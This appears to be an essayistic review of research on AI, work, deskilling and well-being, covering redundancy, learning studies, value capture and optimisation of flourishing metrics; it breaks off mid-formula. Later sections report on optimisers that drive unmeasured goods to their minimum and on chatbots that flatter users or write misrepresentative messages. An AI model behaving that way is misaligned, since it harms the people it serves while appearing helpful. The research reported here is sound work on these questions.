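Suppose a fishing village has a volunteer lifeboat crew. Then the coastguard starts using rescue drones, which reach people faster and never lose anyone. The crew keep their boat and race it against other villages on Sundays. They are as fit and skilful as before, and the racing may be harder than the rescues were, so perfectionists could say that nothing important has changed. But the crew used to get out of bed at three in the morning because somebody would drown if they didn't, and racing doesn't give them a reason like that.

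This seems to me a real loss, and making the races harder would not repair it. But we have to weigh it against what the drones do for everybody else. If they save even one more life a year, the crew should be glad to have them. People need help because something has gone wrong, or might, so they are usually better off needing less of it. If a doctor were sorry that a vaccine had ended malaria because she enjoyed treating it, she would have her priorities wrong.

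Bostrom's artificial purpose is meant to restore a reason of this kind. A villager could arrange to be miserable unless the crew won, so the crew would have to win to help him. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. His more natural version, in which a community cares how its team does, is more convincing. The rowers also need each other, since a boat with an empty seat can't race. Games can create real dependence, though the players could end it at any time by agreeing to play something else.

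Some needs are for a particular person. A widower may want his daughter to visit, and no machine can be his daughter, however well it keeps him company. On Wolf's account, a life spent on relationships like this can be meaningful. But the need lasts only as long as he wants his daughter in particular. If he becomes content with an AI companion, she may not be needed there either.

Meaning may also not require making a difference. As Hammerton explains it, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a person's devotion to the good to produce some value in the world. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone can now. This could plausibly be enough for someone who loves music or the stars, but it is much less plausible for someone who loves other people, because loving them normally includes wanting to do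 things for them.

Hammerton suspects that many readers will not see why deep redundancy deserves so much attention, since it depends on technology that might remake human beings altogether. Bostrom answers that people may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and that extreme cases help to show what they value. Hammerton finds these points excellent but complains that the book never returns to them. Shallow redundancy is the nearer problem, and researchers can study it in people who have already lost or given up their work.

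### Separating work from income

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging them. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies and reported that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work.

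Unemployed people also lose income, however, and people with poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, avoided both difficulties with an experiment among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who are not legally allowed to work there. They randomly assigned small areas of the camps to one of three arrangements for eight weeks:

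| Group | Weekly payment | What people did | Change in well-being index compared with first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 taka (about $0.60) | Answered a short survey | – |
| Cash | 450 taka (about $5.30) | Answered a short survey | +0.06, not statistically significant |
| Work | 450 taka on average | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | +0.21 |

The job took about two and a half hours a day. Workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and several other measures. People with work were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which would have been hard to fake to please the researchers.

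After the eight weeks, about 70 per cent of the workers agreed to work another week without pay. More than half agreed even though they could have earned about $2.50 for answering a brief survey instead. Nearly all of those who wanted to continue completed the extra week.

These results are strong evidence that work can be good for people apart from the money, but it is less clear why. Hussam and colleagues told the workers that their records would help aid organisations, but found little sign that serving the community explained the benefit. Meeting people didn't seem to explain it either, and giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. The best clue was that men with jobs ranked their own value to their families higher than men in the control group did, while men who received only cash ranked theirs lower.

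Both groups of men brought home the same amount, so their families needed the money equally. Earning it seems to be what mattered, in a community that expects men to support their families. That expectation might weaken if nobody had a job. The experiment therefore supports the view that being a provider matters to men like these, but it doesn't show that every good life requires it. The refugees were also unusually deprived. At the start, 78 per cent screened as depressed, and they had little else to do.

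An American trial instead gave people enough money to work less if they wanted to. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent.

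In the latest version of the results, the payments reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time with friends or children, or on improving themselves. Their well-being rose in the first year but had returned to the comparison group's level by the end of the third.

This is a weak test of Keynes's fears, though he might have found it discouraging. An extra hour or two of free time a week is far from a life of leisure, and because people received money and time together, the trial can't show what the time alone did. The small fall in employment doesn't prove that people love working either, since few could live on $1,000 a month. There was also some evidence that they couldn't easily adjust their hours, as 44 per cent of those with jobs at the start said they would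 rather work more or fewer hours.

Other American pilots had different effects on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reviewed 30 randomised trials and found that payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those trials paid 500 or more people. Across all 122 pilots it counted, recipients got about $12,000 each, a third of what recipients got in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues.

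Retired people come closer to a life without work, and many of them seem to do well. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues followed 8,113 older Americans in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021). The researchers used differences in retirement that had little to do with health or mood, because illness often causes people to retire and would distort a simple comparison of retirees with workers. They found that retirement increased sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. Work may have been getting in the way of what mattered to these people.

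Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days had hardly changed and they still had no job, but others no longer expected them to have one. This fits the refugee experiment's finding about men and cash, and it suggests that part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation. If so, people might suffer much less in a society where nobody worked than the unemployed do now.

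I would not put too much weight on that hope, because in every one of these studies somebody needed the people taking part. Pensioners often look after grandchildren or sick friends, and they can also look back on decades of work. The refugees who received cash had families who relied on it, and most of the Americans still had jobs. Even if researchers paid a whole town not to work for ten years, its children would still need their parents, and the town would still depend on farmers and doctors elsewhere.

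### Go and chess after AI

Games are the best place to see what happens when machines become better than everyone at something people love doing. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player he would not be at the top. He had other reasons too, including a dispute with the Korean players' association. He has since said that he learned Go as an art in which two people create something together, and that AI made it feel more like looking up the answers.

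Other professionals kept playing and seem to have improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using an AI program to judge how good each one was. They found that players made better decisions after superhuman AI appeared, and that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. The machines may have helped people break old habits, and did not simply make human effort pointless.

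Lee could still be right. Players may have memorised some of the new moves from AI, and the program scores players higher when their play resembles its own. A professional can play better Go than her teacher did and still feel, as Lee did, that less of her play is her own. By Bradford's standard, how much of it is her own depends on whether she understands why her moves are good or only knows that they are.

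Chess players have had longer to adjust, because IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after a boom during the pandemic. Many of those accounts are inactive, so the figure overstates how many people play, but chess has plainly not died out. Go has fared worse in Japan, where far fewer people play it than a generation ago, but the decline began long before AlphaGo and AI can't be the main cause.

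Most chess players lose little when a machine beats the world champion, because they were never going to beat him either. The Go player Lee Sedol had more to lose, since he had spent his life trying to be the best. Nobody ever depended on Lee or on ordinary chess players for good moves, but players still need opponents. A program can play at any strength, yet many people would rather wait a minute for a human stranger who also wants to win.

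## Whether relying on AI weakens human abilities

A chess player who trains with a program finds out how good she is without it whenever she plays a person. People who use AI at work or school test themselves without it much less often, so they may not notice if their own abilities decline.

Suppose a law firm gives its staff an AI system that drafts contracts, and everyone's contracts improve while they use it. After five years, a senior solicitor who used to draft contracts herself may find that she can no longer do it well. A trainee who joined when the system was introduced never learned the skill, because he has never drafted a contract from scratch. Nobody could tell from the quality of the firm's contracts how well either of them would draft without the system.

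Medical writers call the solicitor's loss *deskilling* and the trainee's *never-skilling*. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn bad habits by accepting a system's mistakes.

Never-skilling matters most for the young. The solicitor still knows what a good contract looks like, so she can often tell when the system has gone wrong and could probably recover much of her skill with practice. The trainee can do neither. Children are worse off still, because later abilities depend on earlier ones. Liu, Christian and colleagues point out in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) that a pupil who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra.

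### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. They randomly assigned some of them to work through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?" They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly.

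| Task | People analysed | Final problems solved: AI group / control group | Final problems skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, after a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying. With a pretest that ruled out copying, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

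These people had not lost a skill, since nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. In all three experiments, the extra problems they skipped account for about half of the gap between them and the control group. They had also had less practice, because the control group had just worked through the earlier problems on their own. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel slower and harder. But they tested everyone immediately, so the feeling may have worn off by the next day.

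How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be more willing to try.

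### When students keep working

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. In the study, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the rooms could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. On a test taken afterwards without AI, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

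Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. Students from the AI rooms were more likely to admit breaking its rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it nearly halves the effect. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The students in both groups worked for almost the whole 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They knew that their test scores would affect their pay, whereas Liu and colleagues' volunteers had no such reason to learn. AI may therefore help people who have to keep working after they get an answer and harm those who can stop.

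About 9 per cent of the AI users had the system do the work for them. Graders rated their essays far above the control group's on the day they used AI, but slightly below the control group's a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so the result is only tentative.

Students are poor judges of these effects. Those who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual difference.

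### Homework in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary school pupils in central China, with records covering up to 30 months. Within about six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18 per cent, and the average time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average pupil down to roughly the bottom tenth.

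Scores fell more slowly in the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years' work. The full losses, of 24 and 18 per cent respectively, appeared only after two years, so a trial lasting an afternoon would miss them. Pupils in the lower secondary years lost more than older ones, which is consistent with the concern about never-skilling.

About four in five of the pupils who used AI finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, and this group accounts for most of the loss in exam performance. The AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did almost as well as them in exams.

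Good homework followed by bad exams would be weak evidence on its own that AI weakens pupils' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a pilot analysis, but notes that homework and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. Strömberg and colleagues instead compared changes in AI users' scores with changes in the scores of pupils who never used AI. The two groups had been almost identical before the users started.

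However, this was not an experiment, and the pupils themselves reported when they had started using AI. A boy who loses interest in school might stop studying and begin copying from AI in the same month. The researchers reply that only five pupils suffered a fall this large without using AI. Hardly anyone used it in 2022 and 2023, when boys were presumably losing interest in school too. Loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but such a large result from one county still needs repeating elsewhere. Pupils or teachers also seem to be adapting, as the loss after five months of use fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025.

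### Answers and hints

If AI weakens people's abilities because they stop making an effort, a tool that withholds answers should do less harm. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that teachers helped design, which gave hints but not the solution. A third had only their textbooks and notes.

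Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the third group, which had no AI, and those with the tutor solved 127 per cent more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the third group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the third group. The tutor largely prevented the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to better exam scores.

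PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, and that many pupils copied its mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but people still did worse after using AI in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-5 had the correct solutions.

A well-designed AI tutor can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class based on group problem-solving. Teachers had written worked solutions for the tutor and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. Students typically learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the researchers tested them right after each lesson, so they did not measure how long the learning lasted.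 Harvard students who have chosen physics are also unusually willing to work, so the results may not apply to other students.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which learners used the same AI tool, but researchers steered some of them away from simply taking its answers. This steering raised later test scores in four of the six. They also combined 14 studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, about two-thirds of what human tutoring programmes achieve. This average may differ from the results from China because many of the 14 studies tested tools designed for teaching, whereas the Chinese pupils chose ordinary chatbots and used them as they liked.

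### People who already have the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior ones, to complete tasks using a software library they had never used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, and the assistant had not made the work significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain its code did better than those who let it do the work. Knowing how to program evidently did not prevent the lower scores, perhaps because the participants were beginners with this library.

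The result may not be typical of programming. The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, summarises a meta-analysis of 23 studies which found that coding assistants moderately raised productivity and had no clear effect on learning.

Researchers disagree about who benefits from using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experts can compare the AI's draft with what they would have written, which beginners lack the experience to do. Yet *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated adults kept a modest part of their gains when they lost access to AI, though they were answering questions about the task they had just finished, which is easier than doing a new one.

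The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent in the roughly three months afterwards. Such a fast decline would be alarming if AI had caused it, but it may have other causes. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI may have been different once the system was available. The clinics had also become busier.

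Newspapers gave more attention to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from what they had just written. Critics have questioned the sample size and the analysis of the recordings, and only 18 people came back for the session in which the groups swapped methods. Even if the recordings are right, lower brain activity while using ChatGPT does not mean that using it has done the brain lasting harm.

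*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that junior doctors should perhaps not use AI with patients until they have basic competence. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for keeping AI from experts, who need regular practice without it but have already learned what to look for.

### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI what to believe, what matters and what to say to their partners. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, employs two of the four authors. They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, a woman who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI system to write her comment on a planning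 application, then submit it even though it misrepresents her view.

The most common severe risk, that a conversation would distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Over 50 or 100 exchanges, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted sending what the system had written. One wrote that "it wasn't me", and Anna might one day feel the same about her letters to Ruth.

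A rare problem can still affect many people. If each of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT every week had one conversation, and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be 80,000 a week. Nobody knows whether the rates for Claude apply to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated risky conversations more favorably than usual, and that these became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't say why, since the people who give feedback may have changed.

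They mostly measured the *potential* for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. They also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone's judgement was getting worse. A man who asks for a script before one difficult phone call may be able to manage the next one alone.

Sharma and colleagues do not think losing a skill is always disempowering. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Ferdman would reply that she has stopped using an ability that was good for her to use. They disagree about whether an ability matters apart from what it lets a person do.

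### From Plato to Otto's notebook

People have worried before that a new tool would weaken human abilities, and they have often been wrong. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would harm people's memories and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. The second fear applies very well to a pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay. It is much less true of writing, because readers can study an argument slowly and find the mistake in it.

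Calculators are a closer precedent. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did no worse with pencil and paper, and often did better. The exception was the fourth grade, when children are nine or ten and still learning arithmetic. Heavy calculator use seemed to hold them back. The findings are reassuring for older pupils whose teachers decide when they use calculators. But a chatbot will also work out which calculation to do, which a calculator leaves to the pupil.

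The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the worry rests on a mistaken idea of where the mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, which a healthy person would recall. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. Go players have improved since AlphaGo, which is the kind of result he would expect.

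If he is right, nearly every experiment described above is unfair, because taking AI away from someone and then testing her would be like taking Otto's notebook and concluding that he has a bad memory. Few employers think that only unaided ability counts, but this argument is a serious challenge to anyone who does.

But Otto wrote the entries himself, he trusts them with good reason, and the notebook is always in his pocket. The Turkish pupils had not worked out the answers they copied, nearly half of those answers were wrong, and the pupils often couldn't tell. A chatbot's owner can also change or withdraw it. Clark accepts that people need to learn when to trust such tools. To learn that, they need some knowledge of their own, which a child who has always relied on the tool may not have.

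In The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), Brian Boyd argues that before people can decide what to do about AI, they need a better answer to the question "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" He wrote the piece as the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington. Clark's argument does not answer this question. Suppose a man always has an AI system write his apologies. He and the system together apologise very well, but if he no longer thinks about how he hurt his sister, he is not becoming a better brother. Clark could answer that tools can also help people become who they hope to be, as a diary helps its owner to reflect. Boyd's view allows for that, since he expects people to arrive at more than one good answer.

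### Which abilities are worth keeping

An ability is worth keeping only for its results if nobody would mind losing it once they had a tool that was always available and never wrong. Spotting growths in a colonoscopy seems to be such an ability. Patients want doctors to keep the skill as long as the machine might miss something or break down, but would have no reason to want this after that.

Other abilities seem worth having even then. Suppose an AI system could predict perfectly which of a woman's friends would make her the best husband. A hedonist should advise her to follow the prediction, unless choosing for herself would be more enjoyable. A perfectionist would say that working out whom she loves is part of living her own life, so she loses something by leaving it to a machine, even if the marriage is very good. A desire theorist would say it depends on whether she wants a good husband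 or wants to have chosen him herself.

Many abilities are harder to classify. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* gives the example of a writer who is freed from formatting and can concentrate on whether the argument is true. It argues that handing over mental work is acceptable only when doing so preserves people's higher capacities. It uses Mill's test of asking people who know both higher and mechanical activities which they prefer, and predicts that most will not choose the mechanical ones.

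Mill's test works for a senior solicitor who has drafted contracts with and without AI and can say whether she misses doing it herself. A trainee who has only drafted with AI can't make that comparison, so his contentment doesn't show what he lacks. Children have the same problem with nearly every skill, which is a reason to teach them to do more unaided than they will strictly need. Someone who learned to write as a child can later choose to let AI do most of her writing, knowing what she is giving up.

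## Whether a good life can be measured and optimised

The Chinese pupils' exam scores revealed a decline that their homework marks had hidden. But exams cover only part of what a school is for, and a school that focused only on them would neglect the rest. Developers face a similar problem when they train AI to promote well-being, because they need some score for well-being and have to decide what it includes.

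### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, looks at what scores do to the people who live by them. Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, tells of a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore step counters. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. Value capture, as he defines it, happens when:

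1. A person or group has rich and subtle values, or is still working them out.
2. Their surroundings offer a simple, explicit version of one of those values, usually a number.
3. They adopt that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

A person can use a number as a proxy for what she values and still be in charge of it. Someone who wants to feel fitter might aim for 10,000 steps a day, ask herself after three months whether she feels fitter, and give up the target if she doesn't. An academic has lost that control without noticing if she says she cares about truth but judges each of her articles by how often others cite it.

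Nguyen's main example is American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking them, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings, lost donations and applicants, and mostly gave the mission up. The schools were responding to incentives, but many applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Many governments likewise became eager to rise in the Human Development Index, although no reward depended on it and its creators had warned that it was a gross oversimplification.

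Nguyen accepts that everybody gets values from other people, but he objects to leaving those values unadjusted. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible, and came home from climbing trips happy. He found a version of the value that suited him by paying attention to how each version felt. People who adopt an institution's number can't do this, because the institution needs the number to mean the same thing everywhere. People in England, for example, once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Only locals could say how big one was, so distant officials preferred acres.

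A hedonist can accept this argument, since people whose values suit them will probably enjoy life more. A desire theorist may find it harder to say what John and Shelley lost, because they now want steps and they get them. They resemble Mia, who came to love conspiracy videos, except that they bought the step counters hoping to be motivated. Nguyen thinks consent doesn't remove the harm. He compares such consent to accepting a software licence, which a person can agree to as a whole but can't change.

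He also extends Andy Clark's idea about Otto's notebook. If a notebook can be part of someone's memory, a step counter can be part of how they judge their life, even though its manufacturer decided what it counts. An AI assistant that scored its user's relationships or sense of purpose each day would extend this far beyond exercise.

### Why clear numbers win

People tend to believe what they can take in easily. Psychologists have found that they are more likely to accept a claim printed in a more legible typeface, and Nguyen thinks familiar numbers benefit from the same tendency. Numbers are also easy to defend to strangers. A teacher can report that marks rose by 6 per cent without further explanation, but if she says that a class has become more curious, she has to explain what she saw to people who know the pupils less well than she does.

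Pursuing the same number as other people is also pleasant, because everyone can understand and compare each other's success without having to explain what they care about.

These advantages remain even when people choose the numbers themselves. In an example that Nguyen slightly fictionalises, his university's humanities departments met to defend themselves against budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the group dropped those goals because nobody could track them over several years with changing representatives. He calls this *value swamping*. Unlike in value capture, the group set its own targets, and they lost their subtlety only because so many people had to agree on and use them.

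Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) asks why scores are delightful in games but often deadening at work. A game's points give players a temporary goal, which matters mainly because pursuing it is absorbing. When the game ends, they can set the goal aside and ask whether they had fun. A worker can't set aside her performance rating at the end of the day, and nobody designed it to make her work absorbing. The book therefore encourages people to ask whether they want to play a particular game at all, rather than to avoid scores.

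### What numbers expose

The lack of context that Nguyen regrets also makes numbers useful to outsiders. Parents who can't judge a heart surgeon's technique can still understand a death rate. According to the public inquiry, about 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had become worried and started counting. A surgeon can explain any single death by how ill the child was, but this can't explain the total if other hospitals operate on equally ill children and fewer of them die. The people who know an institution best often have the most to hide, or are just the most used to how things are.

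Publishing such figures can do harm too. New York State began releasing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell by about 40 per cent over the next few years. But David Dranove and colleagues concluded in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had led surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off.

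Nguyen accepts that shared targets are worth having despite their drawbacks for some purposes, such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population. He proposes *value federalism*, in which people pursue some values on the largest scale and leave others to small communities or individuals. This seems right, but the Bristol case suggests that a crude number can also be very useful for detecting that something has gone badly wrong, even when it would be a poor target.

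### What happens to a good that nobody counts

Suppose a student has ten free hours a week. She spends *m* hours practising Spanish on an app that awards points, and *u* hours with her friends, which earn none. Both are good for her, and the first hour of each does her more good than the tenth. Let the true value of her week be

√*m* + √*u*

Her best plan is to spend five hours on each. Now suppose she hands her timetable to an AI system that maximises √*m* + *w*√*u*, where *w* is the weight it gives to her friends.

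| Weight on friends (*w*) | Hours of Spanish | Hours with friends | True value of her week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Her week loses about 5 per cent of its value if the system counts her friends at half their worth, and 29 per cent if it leaves them out. The second loss is so large because the system removes all her time with friends, including the first few minutes, which are the most valuable. Even six minutes with them would add 0.32 to the value of her week and reduce it by only 0.02 through lost Spanish. The table also shows that a very small weight is not much better than none.

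This supports including a rough measure of a neglected good, as long as the measure tracks the good itself. If the system measured friendship by messages sent, it might fill her evening with messages. The example also assumes that the two goods compete for her time and that each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. If she practised Spanish with her friends, maximising one good would help the other. If the tenth hour of each were worth as much as the first, every division of her time would be equally good.

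*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a set of attributes that a person cares about and assumes that she always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and no attribute can fall below some minimum. An AI system keeps increasing a proxy that rises with only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

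How much harm this does depends on how low the minimum is. The student can't spend less than zero hours with her friends, so her week can't be worth less than 3.16. But some goods can keep getting worse, as when neglect turns a friendship into a feud. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation can push the person's true well-being below any given level. This holds when, for every level, the set of possible states at least that good for her is *compact*, which here means roughly that gains in some goods can't make up for an unlimited loss of another.

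Real systems don't have to meet these assumptions. People can correct a proxy when they see its effects, and the same paper finds that such corrections can help. Developers can also limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several works that discuss this. If the student told the system to stop at seven hours of Spanish and leave the rest of her week alone, she could spend three hours with her friends. Her week would then be worth 4.38, even though the system had no information about her friends.

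### Flourishing as a target for AI

Some researchers would like developers to aim at *flourishing*, or living well in many respects, rather than at time spent or approval. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,229 questions for language models, covering character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other religious organisations, directed the research.

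A model gets three marks in each dimension. The first is for questions with right answers, such as exam questions on anatomy and nutrition in the health dimension. The second is for advice on realistic problems, graded by other AI models acting as experts. The third is for how its answers on other subjects bear on the dimension. For example, a model asked about retirement savings can earn credit for relationships by suggesting that the user discuss them with family. The researchers take the geometric mean of the three marks, and then of the seven dimension scores, which penalises uneven scores, as in the Human Development Index.

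None of the 28 models reached 90 out of 100 overall, a threshold the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 came top with 72, scoring 88 for finances but 43 for faith. It answered 74 per cent of the factual questions about religion correctly, but scored 25 when the faith judge graded its answers on other subjects. Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard researcher whose work supplied the other six dimensions, regards religious community as a path to flourishing, not a component of it. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored 78 overall, so including faith changed its score by more than the four points between first and second place.

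The test assumes an objective list on which happiness is one item among several, though VanderWeele chose most of the items partly because nearly everyone wants them. It measures only what models write, so a model would score just as well if everybody ignored its advice. Harmful answers get the lowest possible mark, and so do answers that merely defer to someone else. But sending a grieving man to his sister might do him more good than any advice.

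Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader programme called *positive alignment*. They compare current work on AI safety to a psychology that studied only mental illness, and they want developers to help people live well in addition to preventing harm. They set out hedonism, desire theory, objective list theory and perfectionism but decline to choose between them, because they expect the goods to support one another. For example, developing virtues helps people achieve their goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but in Anna's letters to Ruth a machine supplies the satisfaction and nobody exercises the virtue. In such cases a designer has to favour one theory over another, even if she never names it.

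Laukkonen and colleagues want to measure people's lives. They point out that most existing tests grade a single answer, and call for studies that follow users over time to see whether they become more skilled and independent or merely more attached to the system. Since such studies are slow, they also suggest quicker measures, such as whether a user feels more competent and in control straight after a conversation. The experiments on flattery are a reason for caution about these measures, because people can feel well advised by a chatbot that has only agreed with them.

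Ruan and colleagues offer a formula. They define *Return on Flourishing* as

RoF = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

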